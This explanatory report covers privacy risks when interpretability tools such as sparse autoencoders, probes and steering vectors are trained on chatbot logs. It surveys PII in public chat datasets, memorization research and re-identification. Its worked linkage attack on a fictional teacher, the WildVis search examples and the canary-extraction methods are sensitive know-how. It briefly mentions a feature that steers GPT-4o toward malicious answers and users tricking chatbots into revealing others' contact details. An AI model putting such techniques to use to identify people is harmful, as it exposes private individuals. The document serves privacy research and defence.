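# Privacy risks when interpretability tools are trained on user conversation data

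## What are these tools, and why are they trained on people's chats?

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, converts text into long lists of numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic and produces a reply one word or word fragment at a time. Engineers don't write those numbers, and people can learn almost nothing by looking at them directly. Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers represent. Researchers want to understand why a model refused a request, catch dangerous requests as they arrive, or change a model's behaviour without retraining it.

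Much of this work depends on small auxiliary tools that researchers build on top of an existing model. They train these tools on text, often a great deal of it, and for a chatbot the most useful text tends to be logs of real conversations. People tell chatbots about their health, their jobs and their families. So besides the familiar privacy question about language models themselves, there is the question of whether the tool, or the material researchers publish with it, can retain or expose something about a person whose conversation was used to train it.

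A hypothetical user, Ines Varga, types into a chatbot: "I'm Ines Varga, I teach at Holmby Primary. I need every other Tuesday off for dialysis. Write to my head teacher but leave out the reason." The company that runs the chatbot logs the exchange, and a research team later uses the log.

### From a message to a dictionary

The model first splits Ines's message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adds special tokens that mark where her turn begins and ends. At each layer, it then computes a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for every token, called the token's activation. The model mixes information from earlier tokens into these activations, so the activation for "dialysis" also includes information about the name, the school and the request for leave.

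Researchers choose a layer of the model and collect its activations. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, published in September 2024 by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a typical procedure. Goodfire ran conversations through Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an openly available chat model, and collected each token's activation at layer 19 in a buffer, then shuffled the activations and wrote them to disk. Shuffling keeps related tokens from arriving together during training, but it doesn't change the individual activation vectors.

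Those vectors are the training data for a sparse autoencoder (SAE), also called a dictionary. A model seems to represent far more concepts than a vector has numbers, so each number takes part in many unrelated concepts. A dictionary is meant to separate these concepts by rebuilding each vector from a few active entries in a much longer learned list. Each entry, called a feature, has a direction and, on any given token, a strength.

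Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the equations for the dictionaries they trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a chat model from the company Anthropic. In lighter notation than theirs, the encoder computes $s_i$, the strength of feature $i$:

$$s_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + a_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation, a vector of $D$ numbers. $\mathbf{e}_i$ is a list of $D$ learned weights for feature $i$, and its product with $\mathbf{x}$ is large when the two point in similar directions. $a_i$ is a learned offset. ReLU replaces negative results with zero, which leaves most features silent on most tokens. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

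$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = s_1\mathbf{d}_1 + s_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + s_F\mathbf{d}_F + \mathbf{c}$$

$\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction, $F$ the number of features, $\mathbf{d}_i$ the direction in activation space that belongs to feature $i$, and $\mathbf{c}$ a learned starting point common to all tokens. Training adjusts every weight and offset to make the following loss small:

$$\text{loss} = \|\hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,\big(s_1\|\mathbf{d}_1\| + \dots + s_F\|\mathbf{d}_F\|\big)$$

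This is the loss on a single activation, and training minimizes the average over all of them. The first term is the squared distance between an activation and its reconstruction. The second penalizes every active feature in proportion to its strength, with $\lambda$ setting the size of the penalty. Including the length $\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$ prevents the network from reducing the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the direction vectors. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and in all three fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. Many later projects drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ strongest features on each token, though *Follow the Features* (2026), on choosing training data for language models, still presents the loss with both terms.

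Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that without the second term, the sparsity penalty, a dictionary "could simply memorize the training data". They mean that a network with more features than input numbers can copy any activation without separating it into concepts. This is not evidence that dictionaries trained without the penalty store people's messages, or that those trained with it do not. Even with the penalty, a feature that fired only on one person's details would lower the loss if those details came up often enough in training.

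### Probes and steering vectors

A probe is much simpler. It answers one question about an activation, such as whether the user is asking for something harmful, and usually takes this form:

$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $p$ is the estimated probability that the answer is yes, $\mathbf{w}$ is a list of $D$ learned weights, $b$ is a learned offset, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. Training requires examples that someone has already labelled yes or no. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) saved activations from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o and fitted probes for harassment and violence. Their examples came from a set of 2,610 passages, including multi-turn conversations, that experts had labelled by hand. A passage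 has many tokens but the probe takes one vector, so they used either the last token's activation or the largest value at each position in the vector across the passage.

Steering vectors change behaviour where probes only measure. The usual recipe, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM, Your Style*, set it out, averages the difference between two sets of examples:

$$\mathbf{u} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(\mathbf{h}(x_j^{+}) - \mathbf{h}(x_j^{-})\right)$$

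$M$ is the number of pairs, $x_j^{+}$ is a text that shows the property, $x_j^{-}$ is one that lacks it, and $\mathbf{h}$ is the model's activation at a chosen layer and position, often the last token. Researchers then add a multiple of $\mathbf{u}$ to the model's activations while it writes. If Ines's message were one of the texts, its share of the result would be $1/M$, or a thousandth with a thousand pairs and a fifth with five.

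The tools differ enormously in size. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe on it has 4,097 parameters. The dictionary that Liu and colleagues trained for the same model has 131,072 features, each with an encoder and a decoder vector, for a total of more than a billion parameters. A larger tool has more room to store personal details, but it does not necessarily store any.

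### Passages, labels and release

A newly trained dictionary is a list of numbered features without names. To find out what a feature responds to, researchers run text through the model and the dictionary and collect the passages that activate the feature most strongly, called its top-activating examples. Templeton and colleagues illustrated each feature with excerpts from its top 20 texts, which came from the same dataset they had used to train the dictionary.

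Nobody can inspect a million features by hand, so a language model usually writes the labels. For each feature, Goodfire gave Claude a selection of tokens that had activated it, weakly or strongly, along with the text leading up to them, and asked what they had in common. To score a label, Goodfire tested whether a model could use it to tell a passage that activated the feature from one that did not. If Ines's message were among the passages, another company's model would receive her words before the public saw any label.

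A project therefore leaves behind four kinds of artifact, and their audiences differ.

| Artifact | What it holds | Who can usually see it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers of the dictionary, probe or steering vector; no text | Anyone, once the project posts them online; otherwise its staff |
| Stored activations | One vector per token of each conversation | Staff, and anyone else with access to the disk |
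| Example passages | Stretches of the original conversations, word for word | Staff, the labelling model, visitors to public dashboards, readers of papers |
| Labels | A short description of each feature | Dashboard visitors, and customers of products built on the dictionary |

Weights are the part of these tools that spreads most widely. Goodfire has put dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and describes them as building on its earlier work with chat logs. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025) announces the release of Google's dictionaries for its Gemma 3 models on the same site, under a licence that lets anyone reuse them with credit. A publisher cannot recall files that others have downloaded, although it can close a website. By February 2026 Goodfire had retired the public demonstration that let people browse and adjust the features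 of its first dictionary. Before opening it, the company had removed many features and sample passages, but its filter was for harmful content, not personal details.

Feature dashboards, the pages that show a feature's label, passages and statistics, can also identify the source of the text. On Neuronpedia, a public site that hosts such dashboards, the page *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* lists the dictionary's layer, size and dataset. The dataset is a version of The Pile, a large public collection of web pages, books and other documents. Naming it is good scientific practice, but also lets visitors search it for the rest of a passage.

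### Why chat logs

Although web text is plentiful and raises fewer concerns, Goodfire chose to train on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public dataset of a million real conversations with chatbots. Of the several sources it tried, this one produced the most effective features for chat applications. Features from FineWeb, a collection of web pages, were interesting but transferred less well. Goodfire guesses that many of the features that govern a chatbot's behaviour fire on the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation, which ordinary web pages do not contain. Mixing chats with web text and other sources produced a greater variety of features, but more of them almost never fired, and Goodfire's qualitative impression was that they were less suitable for steering.

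Soon afterwards, Kissane and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled comparison in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*. They trained two dictionaries on the same small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, with identical settings. One used 400 million tokens from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the other used 400 million from The Pile. On chat text, the chat-trained dictionary accounted for 81% of the variation in the activations with 57 active features per token, while the Pile-trained dictionary accounted for 75% with 75 active features. On text from The Pile, the Pile-trained dictionary did better, as one would expect.

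The more telling test measured how many features each dictionary needed to rebuild the "refusal direction", which earlier research had identified as the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions. It took more than 32 features from the Pile dictionary to beat one from the chat dictionary. The choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. A dictionary trained on chats using the base model, the version before any chat training, rebuilt the direction better than one trained on The Pile using the chat model. Even a dictionary trained only on the users' half of the conversations, about 100 million tokens that would include Ines's sentence about dialysis, rebuilt it better than the Pile dictionary.

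These results come from one small model, with one dictionary per dataset, and Kissane and colleagues present them as preliminary. Their explanation is still plausible. A dictionary has a limited number of entries, and using one for something rare in the training text lowers the loss very little. Harmful instructions are rare in web text and common in chat logs. By the same logic, a single message from Ines should be far too rare to get its own feature, while a signature block that one heavy user pasted into hundreds of conversations might not be. The claims about Ines and the signature block are inferences from how the loss works, and the experiment did not test them.

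It is less clear how much chat data a project needs. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who work on interpretability at Google DeepMind, reported that they had trained the chat-model dictionaries in their first Gemma Scope release on pretraining text, the documents from which a language model first learns, formatted to look like user prompts. The results were disappointing, so they tried retraining the dictionaries from scratch on chats alone and briefly tuning the existing ones on chats. Both helped about equally, and they now recommend tuning on "a bit of chat data", which takes less compute. The tuned dictionaries still closed only about half the gap to plain linear probes at detecting harmful requests. The team has since cut back its basic research on dictionaries but still makes them. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* promises that every dictionary trained on a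 base model will have a counterpart tuned for the chat version.

At OpenAI, Tillman and Mossing followed a similar order in April 2025. They trained a dictionary of about half a million features on 136 billion tokens of pretraining text, then tuned it on 7.7 billion tokens of "chat-formatted conversations", about 5% of the total. That phrase could mean real users' logs or synthetic dialogues. Their settings list eight training epochs, or passes over the data, whereas Templeton and colleagues made a single pass. Repeated passes make a network more likely to retain traces of details in the data.

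Liu and colleagues (August 2026) trained their dictionaries on a single mixture of 500 million activations, of which about 35% came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, 64% from The Pile and 1% from examples of misbehaving models. Roughly 175 million activations therefore came from real conversations, though the paper used the dictionaries only to help interpret some steering vectors.

One exception is OpenAI's dictionary of 2.1 million features, which Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained only on pretraining documents and then applied to chats in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They isolated a "toxic persona" feature that could push GPT-4o towards or away from malicious answers, so a dictionary can be useful for studying a chatbot without being trained on chat logs. To interpret the features, however, they searched LMSYS-Chat-1M for top-activating examples, and the paper prints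 excerpts from users' chats, with names replaced by placeholders such as "NAME_1".

### What could go wrong for Ines

Privacy researchers distinguish several ways in which a trained system can give people away, and the terms are easy to confuse.

A dictionary has memorized Ines's message if its weights retain details specific to it, for example in a feature that fires on "Varga" near "dialysis" and on nothing else. Memorization is not itself an attack, and it doesn't harm her until someone performs extraction, which means recovering the content of her message starting from the tool. A stranger might get a language model to recite training text directly, but a dictionary's decoder produces vectors, which would have to be turned back into words.

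Membership inference reveals less, because the attacker already has the text and learns only whether it was in the training data. For example, the head teacher might find a copy of Ines's message on a school computer and want to know whether the dictionary was trained on it. If a dictionary was trained on a named public dataset, the answer is hardly a secret, since anyone can download the dataset and search it. The answer is a secret when the logs are private, and a more sensitive one when they come from a particular group, such as the users of a kidney clinic's chatbot, because confirming that someone's message is in the logs then discloses their illness.

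In attribute inference, the attacker knows some facts about a person and uses them to deduce others. A colleague who knows Ines's name, her school and her absences on alternate Tuesdays uses a probe's output or the text on a dashboard to work out that she is on dialysis. This can work even if her message was never in any training set, as when someone runs a probe for chronic illness over her later conversations.

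In activation inversion, someone who obtains the file of activation vectors that the research team saved to disk tries to reconstruct the sentences that produced them. The attack doesn't depend on whether the dictionary memorized anything, and it would work just as well if the team had never trained one.

### Three sources of exposure

If an interpretability project reveals Ines's illness, the leak could have come from three sources. First, the tool's weights may retain traces of her message from training. Second, the underlying language model may have memorized her details during its own earlier training, and a steering vector or an amplified feature may only make the model output them. Third, the text that researchers show beside the tool may contain her details, either in example passages or in labels written from them. Stored activations belong with this text to the extent that inversion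 can recover the conversation from them.

A thought experiment can distinguish the three sources. Suppose the tool were rebuilt without Ines's message and everything else stayed the same. If her details no longer came out, the tool's training was responsible. If they still did, the source is the model or the published text, and searching the passages and labels will usually show which. Published text can expose chats that the tool was never trained on. OpenAI's persona dictionary had no chats in its training data, so its weights could not have picked up anything from LMSYS-Chat-1M, but the paper still included excerpts from those chats.

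The remedy depends on where the data is stored. A project can quickly delete a passage from its own dashboard. Removing a trace from the dictionary's weights means retraining the dictionary, and copies that others have downloaded will still contain it. If the language model itself memorized the text, the people who built the tool can do little except withhold the features that bring it out. The same distinction matters when interpreting evidence of a leak. If a steering vector made a model recite a stranger's phone number, that would be alarming, but it would show that the model had memorized the number, and the vector might contain no trace of it.

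## What personal information do public chat datasets contain?

Ines is fictional, but real chat logs used to train a dictionary will include messages like hers. Several research groups have searched public chats for personal information, and their estimates range from 8% of conversations to more than 70%. Much of the gap comes from differences in what each group counted as personal, so the percentages are hard to interpret without knowing each group's methods.

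### Where the conversations come from

Goodfire, Kissane and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all trained their dictionaries on LMSYS-Chat-1M. The dataset's makers ran a free website where anyone could talk to 25 language models without registering. Over five months they logged conversations from 210,479 IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) think most visitors were hobbyists and researchers trying out the models. People testing a chatbot probably confide in it less than people who rely on one, so a company's own logs may be more personal.

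Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI built WildChat by hosting two free chatbots on Hugging Face, one running GPT-3.5 and the other GPT-4, and publishing the conversations of visitors who agreed to it. The first release had a million conversations. The institute kept the service going, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports nearly 4.7 million in the latest version, WildChat-4.8M. Many researchers use a smaller version that has nearly 3.2 million conversations and leaves out the toxic ones.

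| Dataset | Conversations | Period | Released with the text | Removal of personal details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1 million | April to August 2023 | Model, language, moderation labels, redaction flag | Makers deleted conversations with PII; some names appear as placeholders |
| WildChat, first release | 1 million | From 2023 | Time, country, state, hashed IP address, browser headers | Automatic, with Microsoft's Presidio |
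| WildChat-4.8M | About 4.7 million | March 2023 to July 2025 | As in the first release | Automatic |

ShareGPT has less structure. It grew out of a Chrome extension that let people post their ChatGPT conversations on a public website, and researchers have shared copies since early 2023. As a rough indication of its size, Zheng and colleagues list 370 million tokens of training data for one version of Vicuna, a chatbot trained on ShareGPT. People chose which conversations to post, so the collection consists of isolated exchanges and is a poor source for following anyone over time.

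New collections continue to appear. The website behind LMSYS-Chat-1M also produced Arena Human Preference 140K, which covers April to July 2025, according to *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026). In September 2026, a Hugging Face dataset called *sharetrawl* held 244,484 publicly shared conversations from nine platforms, and its maintainers add more every week. Anyone who downloads it must agree to delete any conversation that the maintainers report as taken down.

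### What happened to the names in LMSYS-Chat-1M

It is hard to tell how Zheng and colleagues protected the people whose conversations LMSYS-Chat-1M contains. They write that the dataset contains "raw conversation text without any processing", and in the next sentence that they did their best to remove conversations containing personally identifiable information. Both statements can be true if they deleted whole conversations and left the rest unedited.

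But the released files also include a redaction flag, which *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) lists among the dataset's fields. Such a flag makes sense only if someone edited some of the text. The "NAME_1" placeholders in the excerpts that Wang and colleagues printed also suggest editing. OpenAI's team could have inserted the placeholders, but the flag makes it more likely that the dataset's makers did. Most probably, the makers removed some conversations, replaced names in others, and used "raw" to mean that they had not filtered out duplicates and low-quality chats.

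Replacing a name with a placeholder can leave other identifying details in the text. Ines's message would begin "I'm NAME_1, I teach at Holmby Primary", and it would still mention the dialysis and the alternate Tuesdays. Zheng and colleagues do not name a tool for finding PII or give an error rate, so it is unclear how many real names were missed.

### What "Trust No Bot" found in WildChat

Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) examined WildChat much more closely in *Trust No Bot*. They studied the text left after the dataset's makers had run it through Presidio, a program that looks for personal details mainly using fixed rules.

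The researchers drew 5,000 English conversations from the first release, taking only one from each hashed IP address so that heavy users would not dominate. They left out conversations with identical openings and ones where the user typed fewer than 20 characters. A detector from Microsoft's Azure service marked PII in more than 20 categories, and GPT-4 sorted the conversations by task and by sensitive topic. When the researchers checked samples of GPT-4's labels by hand, they agreed with 89% of the task labels and 87% of the topic labels, after discarding one topic that GPT-4 labeled poorly.

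The detector flagged text as PII in more than 70% of the queries, even after the first round of removal. Almost 15% of the queries mentioned a sensitive subject outside the usual definition of PII, such as sexual preferences or drug use. GPT-4 classified 4.1% of the sample, about 200 conversations, as healthcare.

The detector found PII in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. Mireshghallah and colleagues call these contexts unexpected, because someone who wants a translation isn't setting out to talk about anybody. The PII probably gets in when users paste whole documents, such as a letter to be translated or a code file with the programmer's name and email address at the top. Both rates are well below the overall 70%, so most of the PII must be in other kinds of conversation. Personal names were most common in story writing and role-play.

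There is reason to read the 70% figure cautiously, partly because most of it consists of names of people and organizations. An organization's name usually doesn't identify a person, but a question about a large bank's fees would still count. Many of the personal names belong to characters in stories, and the researchers acknowledge that it would be very difficult to tell whether a user had written about a real neighbour or an invented one.

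The detector also mistook fragments of code for web addresses and organizations. None of the strings it marked as international bank account numbers were account numbers, but most were access keys for online services, which can be just as damaging to leak. Mireshghallah and colleagues discarded the categories with the most errors, including passport numbers, although one of the supposed passport numbers was real.

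The rarer categories are stronger evidence, because when the researchers checked the email addresses, street addresses and IP addresses by hand, almost all the labels were correct and many of the details belonged to real people. The detector also missed things that a reader would consider private, such as work emails copied in full and questions about the user's own drug use. The 70% figure overestimates how many conversations name a real private person, and it leaves out much of what could embarrass one. The study gives no figure for how many conversations would let a stranger identify someone.

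The sample also differs from the data a dictionary would be trained on. Requests for explanations were the most common in the sample with one conversation per address, while requests for stories were the most common in a random sample that kept the heavy users. A dictionary trained on all of WildChat would therefore get a larger share of fiction, much of it erotic and written by a small number of people. The service may also have attracted users who did not want their requests tied to an OpenAI account. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found that WildChat's users behaved more like the heaviest users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot than like typical ones.

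Mireshghallah and colleagues scanned 1,000 ShareGPT conversations and found a broadly similar mix of PII. They did not test LMSYS-Chat-1M, so applying their rates to the dictionaries trained on it would be guesswork.

They reported their findings to WildChat's makers, who took steps to remove more personal information, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026). The current download may therefore contain less of it than the one they studied. Some people who use the dataset seem unaware of the problem. *PromptPrint* (2026), a study of whether people have recognizable prompting styles, states that no PII remains because the dataset's makers hashed all user identities, but hashing an IP address doesn't remove personal information from the text of a message.

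### Chats that people shared by link

Many people put their own conversations online by pressing a share button, which creates a public link. Search engines indexed some of these pages, and the companies began removing them from search results only after a public backlash. For *Chatbot Confessions* (2026), Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues collected 102,627 shared conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot in August 2025 and successfully analysed 100,342.

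The researchers kept only what users had typed. Pattern-matching rules first replaced structured details, such as email addresses and phone numbers, with coded placeholders. An open model, gpt-oss-20b, running on the researchers' own machine, then searched the conversations for disclosures that follow no fixed pattern, such as a mention of an illness or an employer. The researchers instructed it to ignore public figures and well-known places, and to rate each disclosure by how sensitive and identifying it was.

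The model found 9,623 privacy issues in 8,131 conversations, or 8.1% of the total. It rated about three-quarters of the issues as low risk and 23% as high or critical. The most common types were these:

| Type of detail | Issues found |
|---|---|
| Location, mostly addresses | 3,485 |
| Profile, such as names, jobs and family | 2,217 |
| Account and government identifiers | 1,030 |
| Contact details | 829 |
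| Financial details | 447 |
| Health | 327 |
| Passwords and access keys | 250 |

The 8% is much lower than WildChat's 70% partly because the model didn't count every name. The people in this study had also chosen to share their chats and presumably withheld the most private ones, so Mollaeefar and colleagues consider their figure a lower bound.

The researchers' accuracy check suggests a larger undercount. Three privacy experts read 200 of the conversations. They agreed with 83% of the model's flags, but the model had missed 31% of the conversations in which they saw a problem. It overlooked many jobs and employers, and it reported about twice as many locations as the experts did, so the count for locations, the largest category in the table, is probably too high. The experts found disclosures in 31 of the 117 conversations that the model had passed as clean. If those 117 were typical of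 all the conversations it passed, the true rate would be around 30%. This is only a rough guide, because the researchers deliberately chose a mix of conversations with and without problems, but 8% is more likely to be too low than too high.

The study also examined when people disclose personal information during a conversation. The model found 1,182 disclosures in 407 of the longest conversations, with 60% in the last quarter of the user's messages and about 13% in the first. People may relax as a conversation goes on, but Mollaeefar and colleagues accept that the nature of the task could explain the pattern equally well. Someone drafting a letter, for example, may add the real names and dates only when it is nearly finished. Either way, an interpretability project that used only the opening of each long conversation would leave out much of this material. The long conversations were only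 2% of the collection, however.

Public datasets contain only fragments of a person's chat history, whereas a chatbot company holds all of it. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, obtained complete histories from paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A language model classified 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages as containing personal information. The median user had disclosed some within the first 14% of their history. This study is probably the best available guide to the private logs that a company's interpretability team might use, although its volunteers came from an online work platform and only four countries.

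### How separate chats become one person's record

So far, each conversation has stood alone. WildChat's metadata allows anyone to put some of them back together.

Hashing turns an IP address into a string of characters. People can't read the address from the string, but the same address always produces the same string. Two chats with the same string therefore came from the same internet connection, and often from the same person. WildChat also includes two headers that a browser sends with every request. One lists the user's preferred languages, and the other describes the browser and device. These headers can help distinguish two people who share a home connection but use different phones.

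Hicke and Tomlinson used the hashes to follow people's habits over time in WildChat-4.8M. To exclude shared networks, such as those of offices and universities, they dropped any hash that appeared with more than three countries, states or languages, or with more than 161 conversations. This removed only 3,099 hashes but 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the total. The remaining data had 2,522,330 conversations from 1,830,631 hashes. They warn that the method is imprecise, since a household can share one IP address and one person can use several.

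Suppose Ines had never typed her name or her school's. WildChat's metadata would still place her in a region of 900,000 people, and the same hash and headers would appear on three chats over one spring. These numbers are invented.

| Month | What she asks for | Who could have written it |
|---|---|---|
| March | A spelling worksheet for her class of six-year-olds | About 5,000 primary teachers |
| April | Low-potassium meals for the days when she has dialysis | About 600 patients |
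| May | A notice for her choir's performance of Fauré's *Requiem* on 14 June | 40 singers, once someone finds the concert |

No single message identifies her. But an online events calendar shows only one choir performing that piece on that date. If teachers were spread evenly through the region, the number one would expect among 40 singers is

$$40 \times \frac{5{,}000}{900{,}000} \approx 0.2$$

A group that size would usually contain no primary teacher. So if the choir's website mentions that one of its altos teaches at Holmby Primary, a reader has very probably found the author. The April message, which on its own could have come from any of 600 people, now reveals that a particular teacher is on dialysis. The chats contain no name, address or phone number for a redaction program to replace. The reader could still be wrong, for instance if Ines's sister sings in the choir and borrows her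 laptop.

Most WildChat users have too few conversations in the dataset for this attack to work on them. *Bowling with ChatGPT* reports that nearly 95% of the dataset's 2.6 million users have only one conversation and about 99% have fewer than ten. That leaves well over 100,000 users with at least two conversations, and roughly 26,000 with ten or more.

Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built *WildVis*, a website that makes it easy to link conversations from the same user. Researchers can use it to search WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, typically in about half a second. Clicking on a hashed IP address brings up every WildChat conversation that came from it. To demonstrate the tool, Deng, Zhao and colleagues searched for a few words that an earlier study had quoted from a journalist's chat. They found the conversation and, with one more click, all 15 of that user's conversations that the study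 had analysed.

They also used a five-word phrase to retrieve the original of an example in "Trust No Bot", even though Mireshghallah and colleagues had altered the names and other PII in the examples they published. Replacing the names in a quoted passage therefore does little to hide its source when the dataset is public and searchable.

LMSYS-Chat-1M is safer in this respect. Zheng and colleagues list no IP address or hash among its released fields. Someone who traced a passage to the dataset could find the rest of that conversation, but would have no such identifier linking it to the same person's other chats.

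Even with the hashes removed, conversations by the same user can sometimes be linked through their text. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works on WildChat. They grouped conversations by hash and browser headers to establish who had written what, then hid the grouping for the most recent quarter of the data. To guess who wrote each of those conversations, they converted its text into a vector with a Google model and looked for the most similar earlier conversation.

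The attack correctly identified at least one conversation for up to about 10% of the known users, at a setting that also wrongly matched 10% of users who had no earlier conversations in the pool. Programs that rewrote the text to disguise its style made almost no difference. For about 30 programmers in a separate dataset of coding sessions, the success rate was between 50% and 75%, probably because people return to the same project repeatedly. The attack is weak on general chats, and half the WildChat conversations in the study had 45 words or fewer from the user, but it shows that some people remain recognizable without any metadata. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), on how people write stories with chatbots, describes linking chats from several IP addresses when they seemed to come from one user. The researchers did not try to identify anyone.

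A linked history also makes it possible to guess facts that the person never stated. Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which their volunteers described their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, and used Llama-3.3-70B to infer three facts from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. The paper is inconsistent about whether place names were also removed. If they were left in, they could account for some of the success with country. The model's errors followed stereotypes. It classified half of the women as men, often because they asked about technical subjects, and put no user aged 45 or over in the correct age group. Errors like these could lead to false information being recorded under a person's name.

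### Other people in the conversation

Chats also contain details about people who never used the chatbot. Deng and colleagues used WildVis to search for WildChat conversations that contained both PII and the words "Visa Officer". Several came from one IP address, whose user appeared to work for an immigration firm and had pasted in sensitive information about its clients. The search used WildVis's filter for redacted conversations, so a flag marking conversations with personal details removed can also help a stranger find those that still contain sensitive information.

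The examples in "Trust No Bot" include a professor's recommendation letter containing a student's marks and a message about a business deal that names the other party. Some users had tried to trick the chatbot into giving them another person's phone number or home address. Mollaeefar and colleagues counted 1,492 disclosures of names, but their total combines users' own names with other people's, so the share of each is unknown.

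Hashing users' IP addresses does not protect the other people they mention. If a tenant's landlord, solicitor and former partner each ask a chatbot about the same dispute, their conversations will have different hashes, but a search for the tenant's name will find every conversation where the redaction program missed it. The users clicked through an agreement before typing, but the tenant did not and is unlikely to know that the conversations exist.

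## What is known about memorization in language models trained on private text?

Chat logs contain names, illnesses and access keys, but a network trained on them could in principle learn general patterns without retaining these personal details. Researchers have spent years measuring how far language models do this. They have studied interpretability tools much less, so predictions about a dictionary or a probe have to start from the language-model results, which vary greatly with the training setup.

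Some memorization is useful, since a model has to retain facts to answer history questions. The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) uses the term "unintended memorization" for memorizing sensitive details that don't help a model with other text. Ines Varga's dialysis would be an example of such a detail.

### The canary test

Nobody knows in advance which secrets a model has stored, so Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, planted their own. They added an invented secret, called a canary, to the training text. After training, they checked whether the model gave it a higher probability than equally plausible secrets that had never been in the text. They called the result its exposure:

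$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 N - \log_2 r$$

Here $N$ is the number of possible secrets, and $r$ is the canary's rank among them, from most to least probable.

Suppose a researcher plants the sentence "Ines Varga's locker code is 4719" in the training data, then ranks all 10,000 four-digit codes by the probability the model assigns them. If 4719 ranks 5,000th, its exposure is 1, which is typical of a code the model has never seen. At rank 625 the exposure is 4, and at rank 1 it is 13.3, the maximum. Each extra point halves the number of guesses an attacker needs when trying codes in that order.

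Carlini and colleagues trained a small model, with about 600,000 parameters, on five megabytes of financial news plus the sentence "The random number is 281265017". The model ranked the planted number as the most probable of the billion possible nine-digit numbers, which gives an exposure of about 30. The second most probable number differed by one digit and was about one-fifteenth as probable. The sentence appeared only once in the text, but the model went through the text many times during training. In a run on a tenth of the data, exposure reached 3 after one pass and 8 after three.

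The researchers recovered the secret number with a search that extends the most probable partial numbers first, which took about 100,000 queries instead of a billion. Typing "The random number is" would not have revealed it, because the most probable next digit was 0, which was wrong.

The same paper shows how much memorization depends on the setting. Google's Smart Compose, which suggests endings for sentences in emails, was trained on billions of word sequences. A canary planted 10,000 times in its training data reached an exposure of only 10, and very rare canaries left no measurable trace. The researchers also trained small models on the emails of individual employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. They tested for ten real credit card and social security numbers and recovered three from the models.

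### Recovering real training text

Later teams used only prompts to extract real training data from much larger models. They recovered word-for-word passages, some with contact details, from OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2021 and from ChatGPT in 2023, as Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) recount in *TRAP*. These attacks showed that a widely used model could recite its training text, but not how likely it was to recite any particular person's text.

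A model's correct output isn't always memorized. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out in *How much do language models memorize?* that a model can give the value of $2^{100}$ without having seen it before. They trained models on web text with duplicates removed, then tested how often the models could finish a passage from its first half. As the training sets grew, the success rate on training passages fell until it almost matched the rate on unseen passages, so the remaining successes were good guesses. Researchers who count leaked names therefore need to know how many of them a model would have produced without training on the private data.

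### How much can a model hold?

Morris and colleagues also measured how much room a model has for memorization. They trained small models on sequences of 64 tokens, each token drawn at random from a list of 2,048. A random token carries 11 bits of information, so a sequence carries 704. Because random sequences contain no patterns, a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. For $n$ sequences, the number of bits memorized is

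$$M = 704\,n + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(x_i)$$

where $p(x_i)$ is the probability that the trained model gives to sequence $i$. The logarithms are negative, so $M$ is close to zero for a model that has learned nothing and equals $704n$ for one that has learned everything.

As the researchers added training sequences, the amount memorized, $M$, rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.86 million parameters memorized about 25 million bits, the equivalent of 36,000 complete sequences. Storing the parameters at twice the precision raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

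Other setups give different figures. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found about 2 bits per parameter for facts that a model had seen 1,000 times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits. But *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to its own family of models and found 0.78 bits per parameter. The capacity of a new kind of network would have to be measured, because nobody can safely infer it from these figures.

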